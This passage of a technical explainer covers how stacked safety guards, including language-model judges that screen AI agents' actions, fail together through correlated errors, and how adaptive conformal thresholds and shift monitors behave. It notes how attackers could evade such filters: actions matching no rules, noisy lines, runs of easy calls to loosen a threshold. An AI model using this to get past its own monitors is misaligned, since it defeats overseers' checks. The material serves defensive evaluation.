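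Stage-wise calibration most clearly helps when the bank replaces its recognizer. The bank doesn't need to recalibrate a guard that it calibrated on human transcripts, since neither the guard nor those transcripts have changed. A whole-pipeline certificate is no longer valid, but the bank may be able to renew it without new labels, because changing the recognizer doesn't change which calls are fraudulent. The bank can run its stored recordings through the new recognizer and recalibrate, but if it kept only the old transcripts, it has to collect new calls.

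## Why several guards often fail together

Overlapping errors are less harmful in a chain of models but more harmful when several guards check the same call in parallel. If the system blocks a call whenever any guard flags it, a harmful call gets through only when every guard misses it, which happens more often when their errors overlap.

Designers who stack guards hope that the miss rates will multiply. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail together, the failure rate stays at 10%, so nine of the ten add no protection.

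Most real stacks fall somewhere in between. For two guards with miss rates p₁ and p₂ that check the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact joint miss rate:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here φ is the correlation between the two guards' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both guards miss exactly the same cases. Two guards that each miss 10% of harmful cases jointly miss 1% when φ is 0, 4.6% when it is 0.4 and 10% when it is 1. With a correlation of 0.4, the second guard still catches more than half of the harmful cases the first one misses, but the joint miss rate is nearly five times what it would be if the misses were independent.

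### Guards that read the same transcript

Guards that read the same corrupted transcript can't correct it, however different they are. Suppose the bank uses a list of rules, a small classifier and a large language model from another company. Each guard's verdict depends only on the transcript z, so any combined verdict, V(G₁(z), G₂(z), G₃(z)), does too, and the three guards together are equivalent to a single guard that reads z.

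In the earlier example with 60% of harmful calls on noisy lines, 188 out of 1,000 harmful calls had corrupted transcripts, and the guard missed half of those. Suppose it missed them because their transcripts looked completely harmless, so any other transcript guard would miss them too. Each guard also misses 5% of the harmful calls with adequate transcripts, independently of the others.

The bank could instead add a guard that takes the audio as input. Suppose this guard is worse overall, missing 20% of harmful calls with adequate transcripts and, because noise affects it too, 40% of those with corrupted ones.

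| Guards | Missed calls if the rates multiplied | Calls that all the guards miss |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript guard | 135 | 135 |
| Two transcript guards | 18 | 96 |
| Three transcript guards | 2 | 94 |
| One transcript guard and one audio guard | 32 | 46 |

No number of transcript guards can bring the total below 94 missed calls. The audio guard would miss 238 calls on its own, far more than a transcript guard, but adding it to a transcript guard leaves 46 misses, less than half as many as adding a second transcript guard. The total would be 32 if the two guards' errors were independent, but the same noise causes some of both.

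### Separate authors, same mistakes

In what engineers call a common-cause failure, one cause disables several redundant parts. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three redundant parts of a system. In their own experiment, published in 1986, 27 students at two universities separately wrote versions of the same missile-defense program. More than one version failed on 1,255 of a million tests. Their statistics imply that independent failures would have coincided on only about 126.

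*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. On 429 tests, at least two programs failed, compared with 115 predicted. Many programs made the same geometry mistake of using the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. However, one program's 10,469 failures made up more than half of the total, so much of the gain came from outvoting it.

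Similar training is another reason language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. Replacing two weak guards with two better ones may therefore lower each guard's miss rate but increase the overlap between their misses.

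*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes a weakness that guards can acquire from their training data. Developers often generate the harmless examples with safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful requests. Guards can then learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety, whatever else the response contains. This shortcut was widespread across nine guard models from six families, though stronger in some than in others.

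Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. With an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors, the panel was worth

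n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Better ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost because the models' errors were correlated. Even when all the models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, so agreement was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. Some of these errors are debatable, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

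A vote can also override the members of a group that are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a vote among them was right on only 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. A stack that blocks whenever any guard flags a problem can catch what only one guard detects, but it also blocks on every guard's false alarms.

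### A test on 1,119 agent actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether the combined miss rate of several guards equals the product of their individual miss rates. The guards check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database or publishing a password, before the agent carries them out. The test used 1,119 labeled actions, of which 560 needed blocking, 180 needed a warning and 379 were harmless.

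Yang compared a rule layer with four language-model judges, GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models. The rule layer checks the text of an action against 174 patterns and uses no model. The table shows two typical pairs. Actions sent to a human count as caught.

| Pair | Miss rate of each | Predicted joint miss rate | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
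| Rule layer and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

The rule layer and the judge came close to the prediction, while the two judges missed almost five times as many actions together as predicted. To compare stacks, Yang calculates how many independent guards would produce the same joint miss rate, and calls the result the number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

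where g is the geometric mean of the guards' own miss rates. For the two judges, g is 0.105, so n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3. The second judge added about a third of an independent layer. For the rule layer and the judge, g is about 0.119 and n is about 2.1, slightly more than two independent layers.

When guards differ in accuracy, n can overstate the benefit of combining them. If one guard misses 5% of cases and another misses 20%, including all the cases the first one misses, the second adds nothing. But g is 10%, so n is ln 0.05 / ln 0.10, or 1.3, instead of 1. Yang therefore reports the lowest n possible given the guards' miss rates alongside each result. For the two judges in the table, that minimum is 1.0, so their n of 1.3 reflects a real but small benefit.

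The other pairs followed the same pattern. With escalations to a human counted as misses, any two judges together were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rule layer paired with any judge was worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were worth only 1.65. Mixing vendors didn't clearly help, since pairing a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, with any of the others gave about 1.3 layers. Using a different type of model may not help either, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by a model built specifically to make decisions.

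Yang found no correlation between the rule layer and the judges, but this doesn't prove that their errors are independent. The rule layer and the judge in the table shared only seven misses, and Yang's formal tests could not establish independence for any pair that included the rule layer. On another research team's set of risky commands, every guard missed most cases, and the rule layer's pairs were about halfway between independence and complete overlap.

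### What a guard adds to the others

A guard's own miss rate didn't predict how much it would help a stack. Yang took each possible set of three judges, counted how many of their joint misses another guard caught, and added up the four counts, so an action that several sets missed counts more than once. Escalations count as misses in these figures.

| Added guard | Its own miss rate | Extra catches over the four sets |
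|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud systems | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer and the average judge had almost the same miss rate, but the rule layer added about four times as many catches. The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but didn't help the stack, because they caught nothing that any set of three judges had missed. A developer who looked only at the rule layer's own score would have seen a clear improvement.

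A guard also has to be good at the task. On a separate collection of actions involving cloud systems, databases and similar tools, the default rule layer missed 52.9% of the harmful ones. Even if its errors were independent of its partner's, it would still let through about half of the harmful actions its partner missed. It missed only about 6% on the other two collections, but Yang's project had tuned the rules on one and added rules after finding gaps with the other.

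### When a guard asks for a human

Each guard could also send an action to a human for review. GPT-5.5 did this with 47 of the 560 harmful actions, the rule layer with 3, and the other judges with 2 to 17. GPT-5.5 was easily the most accurate judge if a review counts as a catch, missing 1.4% of harmful actions, but it missed 9.8% if a review counts as a miss, which was much closer to the other judges' rates.

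Counting reviews as catches also made GPT-5.5 seem more useful as an addition to the three Claude judges. It appeared to catch 21 actions that they had all missed, but 8 of those were reviews. Yang lists five conclusions that this choice reversed, each time in GPT-5.5's favor, but "reversed" is too strong for some of them. For example, the apparent benefit of mixing vendors shrank by half when reviews weren't counted, but it didn't disappear.

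The right count depends on what happens after the guard escalates a transfer. Suppose the bank holds every escalated transfer until staff decide, and they approve one in ten of the harmful ones. A guard with GPT-5.5's results would then let through the 8 cases it missed outright and about 5 of the 47 it escalated, a miss rate of 2.3%. If escalated transfers instead went through automatically when nobody answered in time, the miss rate could be as high as 9.8%.

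Human reviewers can also cause guards to fail together. If two guards send the same fraudulent call to the same staff member, one mistake by that person defeats both. Yang's test included no human reviewers, so it can't show how often this happens.

### Hard cases or a shared weakness

Two judges may miss the same action because they share a weakness or because the action is hard for any judge. Difficulty alone could explain the figures for the two judges in Yang's first table. Suppose 7% of harmful actions are hard and each judge misses 84% of them, while each misses 5% of the rest. Within each group the judges' errors are completely independent. Each judge then misses

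0.07 × 84% + 0.93 × 5% ≈ 10.5%,

and together they miss

0.07 × (84%)² + 0.93 × (5%)² ≈ 5.2%.

These are the measured rates, although the judges in this example share no weakness beyond finding the same actions hard.

Yang tried to separate the effect of an action's difficulty from that of a weakness the guards share, rating each action's difficulty by how many other guards missed it. Difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess joint misses, depending on which guards rated the actions and how escalations were counted. A better measure of difficulty might explain more, so the rest isn't necessarily due to a shared weakness. Yang also checked whether disguised commands caused the joint failures, but two judges missed disguised commands together less often than plain commands of similar difficulty.

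This distinction affects what the bank should add next. A different kind of guard could catch what the judges miss if they share a weakness, but if the cases are hard for every kind of guard, the bank needs better information or human review. The rule layer's results suggest that many actions that are hard for judges are not hard for rules.

All these figures come from actions that people or models wrote for testing, and no attacker adapted to the guards. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The joint miss rate for the rule layer and the judge was 1.3%, but it would be 100% if an attacker used only the seven actions that both missed.

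### Choosing the next guard

A guard that reads a different input is the most promising addition, especially when the upstream output may be corrupted. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared guards trained to find conversations in which a model gave a harmful response. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding rare harmful cases without flagging harmless ones, guards that read the response scored up to 0.885, while guards that read only the user's prompt scored between 0.05 and 0.51.

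The second input can be the protected model's activations instead of another text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combined a text classifier with a probe on those activations. The probe's scores were less correlated with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other, even though all three had learned from similar data. Combining the probe with a text classifier also worked better than combining the two text classifiers.

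Using different methods can help even when the guards all read the same input, as long as that input still contains the evidence. *Theoria* (2026) compared three ways of checking written reasoning. At least one method erred on 15 problems, but all three erred on only two of those. The sample is small, and none of the methods could have recovered information missing from the text they checked.

The bank could use a simple rule to check the amount in the transfer order against the limit before any money moves. This is a better option than another transcript guard or even an audio guard. The assistant works from the audio, so its order is for 1000 dollars whatever the recognizer wrote. The rule wouldn't catch every fraud, such as a transfer requested by a caller acting under threat, so the bank may still want an audio guard.

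Whatever it chooses, the bank should measure the joint miss rate by running every guard on the same harmful calls and counting the calls that all of them miss. The test has to use the recognizer's real transcripts. In the earlier example, two transcript guards would jointly miss only 2 or 3 of 1,000 harmful calls if they read human transcripts, but 96 if they read the recognizer's. To compare guards it might add, the bank can run each one on the harmful calls that its current guards miss.

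An evaluation should also measure false alarms on the complete stack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards together, 2.3% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 3.0% for the best safeguard alone. But refusals of harmless requests rose from 8% to 83%, well above the 60% expected from testing the safeguards separately.

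## Adjusting the filter while conditions change

Thresholds, certificates and joint miss rates are based on past cases, so they hold for future cases only if those are similar. At the bank, calls may become less like past ones as more customers call from their cars, the provider replaces the speech recognizer, and fraudsters learn which calls get through.

### What makes a threshold go out of date

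| Change | Assumption it breaks | Does new calibration data fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| More calls come from cars | New inputs resemble the calibration inputs | Yes, if it includes enough calls from cars |
| The provider updates the recognizer | The same model produces all the scores | Yes, after the bank reruns its stored recordings |
| Fraudsters pick the lines where the recognizer is weak | The inputs don't depend on the filter | Only until the fraudsters change their approach |

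All three changes break exchangeability, so the conformal guarantees no longer apply.

Providers often change their models without telling anyone. *Did the Model Change?* (2021) compared commercial prediction services on the same data a year apart. The accuracy of IBM's speech recognizer on spoken digits dropped by 7%, and accuracy changed by more than 1% in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 language model services every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. Two of the providers replied that they couldn't share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

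*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a provider can change the weights, the safety policies or the serving software without changing the address that customers use. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that published test results may then describe a different model from the one in use.

The problem is harder when an attacker chooses the inputs. With a million calibration calls, the bank would know its guard's average miss rate of 8.4% very precisely, but a fraudster who always uses a noisy line would still get through 18.5% of the time. If attempts are independent, the fraudster has an 87% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts.

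The bank could calibrate on recent fraud instead, but those calls show how fraudsters responded to the old threshold. Once the bank changes the threshold, they can look for another weakness, such as a type of background noise that the bank has never treated as a separate group. More data gives a more precise estimate of the filter's average performance, but an attacker needs only one kind of input on which the filter does much worse than average. The bank has to improve the recognizer on its worst inputs or prevent attackers from choosing the kind of input, for example by making callers type the amount.

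Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, trained a small classifier on plainly worded prompts to tell safe requests from 13 kinds of risky ones. Its accuracy was 78.5% on new plain prompts but only 59.1% on prompts with the same kinds of content in disguised wording.

### Moving the threshold after every case

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method that needs no assumption about how the data change. It replaces the fixed error level of an ordinary conformal set with a working error level α_t, which it adjusts after every case:

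1. Build the prediction set for the new case with the working error level α_t.
2. Find out whether the set contained the true answer. Let err_t be 0 if it did and 1 if it didn't.
3. Update the working error level: α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t), where α is the target and γ is the step size.

Suppose the target error rate is 10%, the step is 0.05 and the working level starts at 10%. After a success, the level rises by 0.05 × 10%, to 10.5%. After an error, it falls by 0.05 × 90%, to 5.5%. One error cancels nine successes, so the level stays steady on average when the error rate is 10%. A lower level makes the sets larger, so the guard abstains more often.

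The proof is short. Adding up all the updates over T cases gives

α_{T+1} − α₁ = γ · (αT − number of errors).

The working level can't drift far. Once it falls below zero, the set includes every possible answer, so no error is possible and the level rises again. Once it goes above one, the set is empty, so an error is certain and the level falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the number of errors can differ from αT by at most

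(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / γ = (0.9 + 0.05) / 0.05 = 19.

At most 38 sets (20%) can miss the true amount after 190 calls, and at most 1,919 (10.1%) after 19,000 calls. These limits hold for any sequence of calls, even one an attacker designed. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it covers only the average over the whole stream.

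An average error rate can hide runs of failures. From a working level of 10%, the sets can miss three times in a row, which lowers the level to −3.5%. The guard then abstains on eight calls, which all count as successes, before it starts deciding again. The run can be much longer after a quiet period. A hundred successes in a row raise the level to 60%, and the sets can then miss 14 times in a row. The error rate over those 114 calls is 12.3%, well within the limit. A fraudster could cause this by placing many easy calls first.

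The step size sets how fast the method reacts. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments because larger steps made the level jump around, so the sets alternated between too large and too small. But starting from a level of 10%, the sets could miss up to 23 times in a row with a step of 0.005, compared with three times with a step of 0.05.

In a test on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, the method's error rate over two-year windows stayed close to the target for every stock. A fixed level failed badly on some, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Stock prices suit the method well because the true answer is known the next day.

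### Robots that check their own predictions

Robots also get quick feedback, since they can observe the result of each move. Many robot safety filters rely on a learned value function, which estimates how close the robot will come to a failure, such as a collision, if it does its best to avoid one from now on. A task controller steers the robot toward its goal. When the estimated value of the task controller's next move falls below a threshold, a backup controller trained to avoid failures takes over.

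The value function is the upstream component here, and its errors are usually worst in situations that were rare in training. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) therefore adapts the threshold while the robot is moving. Before each move, the filter predicts the move's value. Afterward, it recalculates the value from the new camera image and records any overestimate. It sets a safety margin from these overestimates, using the working error level from Gibbs and Candès's method. The task controller stays in charge only if the predicted value minus the margin is above a fixed limit. After many bad predictions, the margin becomes infinite and the backup controller takes over regardless of the predicted value.

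The first test used a simulated car that had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. The target error rate was 20%. The researchers also disturbed the car's speed and steering at random, which hadn't happened in training. The table shows the average number of steps in runs of about 600.

| Conditions | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, adaptive | Backup steps, fixed threshold | Backup steps, adaptive |
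|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Random steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

Runs without a filter had 15 to 20 unsafe steps each. The adaptive filter had the fewest in every condition, but it also used the backup controller more, so a stricter fixed threshold might have done as well.

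The second test, a harder driving task with movable obstacles, is better evidence. With a 40% target, the adaptive filter had 44 unsafe steps per 1,000, compared with 140 for the fixed threshold, and it used the backup controller slightly less. With a 10% target, the adaptive filter had 20 unsafe steps per 1,000. But the car reached only about one goal per run with either filter, compared with 5.9 without a filter.

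A step counts as unsafe in these results if the learned value fell below the limit, whether or not the car hit anything. The guarantee has the same weakness because it also relies on the learned value. Under the guarantee, the learned value after a move will, in the long run, be at least as high as the filter's lower bound in a fraction 1 − α of steps. If the value function rates a dangerous position as safe both before and after the move, the filter records no error. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee and don't claim that the backup controller is safe.

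The 20% error limit also applies to all steps combined. The paper applies it to the steps under the task controller alone, but the error rate on those steps could be higher. In the second test with a 20% target, the task controller was in charge for about 576 of 1,000 steps. If all 200 permitted errors fell on those steps, their error rate would be about 35%.

*Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2024) uses the same update rule to set safety margins for robots with noisy motion. Its long-run guarantee also holds on average over time.

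### Testing the system that results

A new threshold changes where the robot goes, so calibration data collected under the old threshold may no longer match. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, deal with this by calibrating in two stages.

In the first stage, they take 10,000 simulated states, let the backup controller drive from each one, and compare the result with the value function's prediction. They use the overestimates to set a margin, and the backup controller takes over when the predicted value is at or below this margin. In the second stage, they leave the finished filter unchanged, run the whole system from new random starting points, and count the failures.

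The test simulated a car overtaking another car with oncoming traffic. Without a filter, the car crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 runs. With five separately trained value functions, each used alone with a margin for 6% error, the failure rates were 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 22%. An ensemble of all five failed in 4% of runs when it could pick a different backup controller at every step, and in 6% when it had to stay with one until the danger passed. The ensemble that could switch at every step did about as well as the best single function, with two failures in 50 runs compared with one. The ensemble is still useful because a designer may not know in advance which function is the bad one.

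The value function with the 22% failure rate also had the largest margin, 2.37 compared with 0.87 for the best one. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the large margin made the backup controller take over far from any danger, in positions that were rare in its training. A large margin is also a sign of a poor value function, so it is hard to tell how many of the failures came from these early takeovers. But failures didn't fall steadily as the margins grew, so a designer can't assume that a stricter threshold is always safer.

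The ensemble also weakens the first stage's guarantee, because the task controller stays in charge if any of the five lower bounds is above zero. Each bound can be wrong 6% of the time, so the highest of the five could be wrong up to 30% of the time. The second stage avoids this problem because it counts actual crashes, regardless of what the value functions predicted. But its sample is small, so two failures in 50 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 12%. The result also applies only if real starting points and traffic resemble the simulated ones.

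The other road users may react to the robot as well. *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) puts conformal margins around another model's forecasts of where nearby agents will move. In simulation, this cut one controller's collisions by 80%. The guarantee assumes that the robot's movements don't change how the others move, which the researchers consider approximately true in many applications. The equivalent assumption is clearly false for a bank's fraud filter, because fraudsters react to what it blocks.

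### When nobody reports the right answer

A robot can check within a fraction of a second whether its prediction was too high, but a content guard that allows a harmful message may never get that kind of feedback. Some bank customers report stolen money weeks later, whereas nobody reports that a chatbot gave someone dangerous instructions.

Counting an allowed call as correct because nobody complained would be a serious mistake. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.05, each such call would raise the working error level by half a percentage point. After 180 of them the level would reach 100%, even though the bank had checked none of the calls.

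Most adaptive methods for hostile conditions assume that the true answer arrives after every prediction, according to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026). *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) allows for answers that arrive only some of the time. Complaints would still be a poor source of answers, because they come mainly from people who notice the harm and have a reason to report it.

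Reviews of doubtful calls have a similar bias. If staff listen only to calls on which the guard abstained, they never hear the ones it mistakenly allowed with high confidence. A separate error predictor doesn't solve this, since its own accuracy can drop on unfamiliar data. The bank therefore needs to send some allowed calls to review at random.

If the guard reviews a random 5% of allowed calls, it can update the working error level after each review. The sample represents all allowed calls, but the guard reacts about 20 times more slowly than if it reviewed every one. If every set suddenly started missing the true amount, the guard would stop deciding after three reviewed errors, which would take about 60 calls.

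Skalse and colleagues developed a method for this situation. For each case, the system randomly either returns a prediction set and learns nothing, or requests the true answer and returns no set. Each true answer shows how every threshold would have done on that case, and the system gives it extra weight to represent the cases without true answers. Over time, the system favors thresholds whose sets are small but still contain the true answer.

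On the 6,404 disguised prompts, the method requested about 5% of the answers. With one typical setting, its sets contained the true category 72% of the time and held three of the 14 categories on average. Gibbs and Candès's method received every answer, about 20 times as many, but its sets were only somewhat smaller for the same coverage.

The formal guarantee is much looser than these results, ensuring an average coverage of only about 48% for the same setting and number of prompts. It also assumes that the attacker, who may know the classifier and the algorithm, chose all the prompts in advance and so can't react to the system's decisions. But a fraudster can hang up and try something else when a call fails.

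### How many allowed calls to review

Harmful cases are rare among allowed calls, so random reviews find few of them. Suppose the bank receives 100,000 calls a month, 1,000 of them are fraudulent, and 60% of the fraud comes from noisy lines. The guard misses 13.5% of the fraud, so the roughly 99,000 allowed calls include 135 fraudulent ones. If staff review 1,000 allowed calls at random, they will find 1.4 fraudulent calls on average, and about a quarter of the time they will find none.

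To show with 95% confidence that at most one allowed call in 1,000 is fraudulent, the bank would need to review 2,995 randomly chosen allowed calls and find no fraud. Detecting a change takes far more reviews. If every fraudster moved to noisy lines, missed frauds would rise from 135 to 185 a month. The bank would need roughly 37,000 reviews for an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

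The bank can find more missed frauds with the same number of reviews by sampling noisy calls more heavily. Noisy lines carry a fifth of the calls but 111 of the 135 missed frauds, so 1,000 reviews of allowed noisy calls would find 5.7 frauds on average. The bank should still review some clear calls, or it won't notice if fraudsters move to clear lines. If it reviews 5% of noisy calls and 1% of clear ones, it should count each fraud it finds on a noisy line as 20 and each one on a clear line as 100. Without these weights, the estimated miss rate would depend on how the bank divided its reviews.

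Skalse and colleagues prove that choosing cases cleverly can't improve on a fixed random rate in the worst case, although it can help if the data have a pattern the designer can use. The difference between noisy and clear lines is such a pattern, at least until fraudsters respond to the extra reviews.

### Weighting for a known change

If the mix of inputs changes in a known way, the bank can reuse its old calibration calls by giving them new weights. The weight of a call x is the likelihood ratio

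w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

If noisy calls rise from 20% to 50% of traffic, each noisy calibration call gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each clear one a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The estimated share of corrupted transcripts rises from 7.6% to 16%, and the bank doesn't have to check any new calls. With these weights, 1,000 calibration calls give an estimate about as precise as 640 equally weighted ones would.

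Gibbs and Candès note that weighting requires a known or very accurately estimated ratio and an unchanged relationship between inputs and true answers. It therefore suits a gradual rise in calls from cars. It can't correct for an updated recognizer, which may make different errors on the same recording. It also fails for a kind of call missing from the calibration data, because there are no examples to give more weight to. To use weighting for fraudsters, the bank would have to know how they will respond to the new threshold.

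### Detecting a change and responding to it

A provider's update is the easiest change to detect. The bank can keep a few hundred recordings with known amounts and run them through the recognizer every night. A deterministic recognizer gives the same transcripts until someone changes it. When the transcripts change, the bank can recalibrate the filter the same day. If the provider lets customers stay on an old version, the bank can test the new version on the same recordings before switching.

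Detecting changes in the calls themselves requires statistical monitoring. One such monitor works like a gambler who starts with one dollar, keeps betting that something has changed, and raises an alarm on reaching 20 dollars. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) presents a monitor of this kind that doesn't need to know the correct answers. It compares the scores of new inputs with those of a fixed reference set, allowing for the limited size of that set. In one test, an image classifier received 8,000 clean images followed by corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images, the new monitor typically raised the alarm after 51 corrupted images, compared with 245 for an earlier method. The earlier method's running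 measure of evidence for a shift had fallen further during the clean images, so it took longer to reach the alarm threshold.

Such a monitor can detect only changes that affect the scores. If all the bank's fraudsters moved to noisy lines, the share of noisy calls would rise only from 20% to 20.4%, and a monitor of all incoming calls would hardly register the difference.

A monitor can also raise an alarm over a harmless change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem with two monitors. One tracks only the inputs, and when it detects a change, the system starts reweighting its calibration data. The other tracks prediction errors after reweighting and raises an alarm if reweighting isn't enough. If only the second monitor reacts, the inputs probably look the same but their relationship to the true answers has changed, as it would after an update to the recognizer.

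In tests on three datasets where that relationship changed, the second monitor took 116 to 190 cases on average to raise an alarm. A method that tracked the error rate directly took 537 to 803. Both methods need the true answer for every case. If the bank reviewed 5% of its calls, it would need about 2,300 calls to collect 116 answers.

After an alarm, the bank can tighten the threshold or stop deciding transfers automatically until it has recalibrated. Tightening keeps the service running, but it depends on scores that may no longer be accurate. If the updated recognizer gives wrong amounts a probability of 0.99, even a very strict threshold will let them through. Stopping is safer if the bank has a fallback that can handle every call. Staff who can review only 200 calls a day can't replace the guard, and fraudsters could set off the alarm on purpose to overload them. Asking every caller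 to type the amount would keep most transfers moving without relying on the recognizer.

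## Putting the parts together in one procedure

If callers type the amount, the bank can check it without a speech recognizer. Designers should look for simplifications like this first, because a pipeline with fewer models needs fewer thresholds and certificates. A designer who can't avoid speech can use a guard that processes the audio directly, train the transcript guard on the recognizer's mistakes, or get a better recognizer.

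### Audio or transcript

The clearest comparison comes from a task unrelated to safety. *From Sound to Sense* (Pang, 2026) tested systems that find an object in an aerial photograph from a spoken description, such as a chimney on the left. All the systems used the same design for locating the object and received the same 500 descriptions. A system succeeded if the overlap between the box it drew and the correct box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

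| What the object finder received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Transcript from a weak recognizer | 53.0% |
| Audio, basic model | 61.2% |
| Audio, best model | 72.0% |
| Transcript from a strong recognizer | 80.8% |
| Correct text | 81.0% |

Transcripts from the weak recognizer did worse than audio because the recognizer often garbled spatial words such as "bottom", which distinguish one vehicle from another. Transcripts from the strong recognizer did almost as well as correct text and beat the best audio model by 8.8 points, although that model started from the same pretrained speech component.

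The test suited the strong recognizer, which had trained on about 81,000 synthetic clips with the same small vocabulary as the test. The task could also be done from the words alone. Neither condition would hold for a frightened caller on a bad line.

Earlier tests on toxic speech had mixed results. In *DeToxy* (2021), a classifier that used audio directly beat a two-step system that worked from machine transcripts. The researchers suspected that the recognizers transcribed unfamiliar kinds of speech poorly. In *Seamless* (2023), transcribing first raised the share of toxic speech detected by more than 8% at the same precision. *An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection* (2024) reports 77% accuracy for a transcript-based system and 71.43% for a direct one. Better recognizers may explain why transcripts did better in the later tests, but the datasets also differ.

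### Guards that take in audio

A model that takes in audio may still rely mostly on the words. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared four such models with pipelines that transcribe speech and pass the text to a language model. For three of the models, Billa built a pipeline that used the same language model the audio model contains. When Ultravox, one of the three, and its matching pipeline both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. An audio guard built on such a model could share many of a transcript guard's mistakes.

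It could also be more sensitive to noise. With background voices as loud as the speaker, the best pipeline lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the audio models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of the tasks. At judging sentiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 2.0 points ahead of the pipeline to 5.6 points behind. Even at recognizing emotion, where tone of voice should help, three of the four audio models did worse than the best pipeline and Gemini matched it. Gemini was better at detecting sarcasm, though. These models are old, so designers should repeat the comparison with current ones.

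*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that takes in audio directly, along with text, images and video. The larger version scored almost 100 on two collections of spoken attacks but 45 on MuTox, the toxic speech dataset from *Seamless*, using a measure that combines precision and recall. The audio tests didn't compare it with a guard that uses transcripts, so they don't show whether taking in audio directly helped.

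Roblox, a game platform, handles millions of minutes of voice chat a day. Transcribing all of it would be too slow and expensive, according to Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024), so the company trained a small audio model instead. But the training labels came from a pipeline that transcribed recordings and ran a text filter on the transcripts. If the speech recognizer missed a threat, the pipeline labeled the clip harmless, and the audio model could learn to make the same mistake. Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) acknowledges that such labels can't fully capture voice chat.

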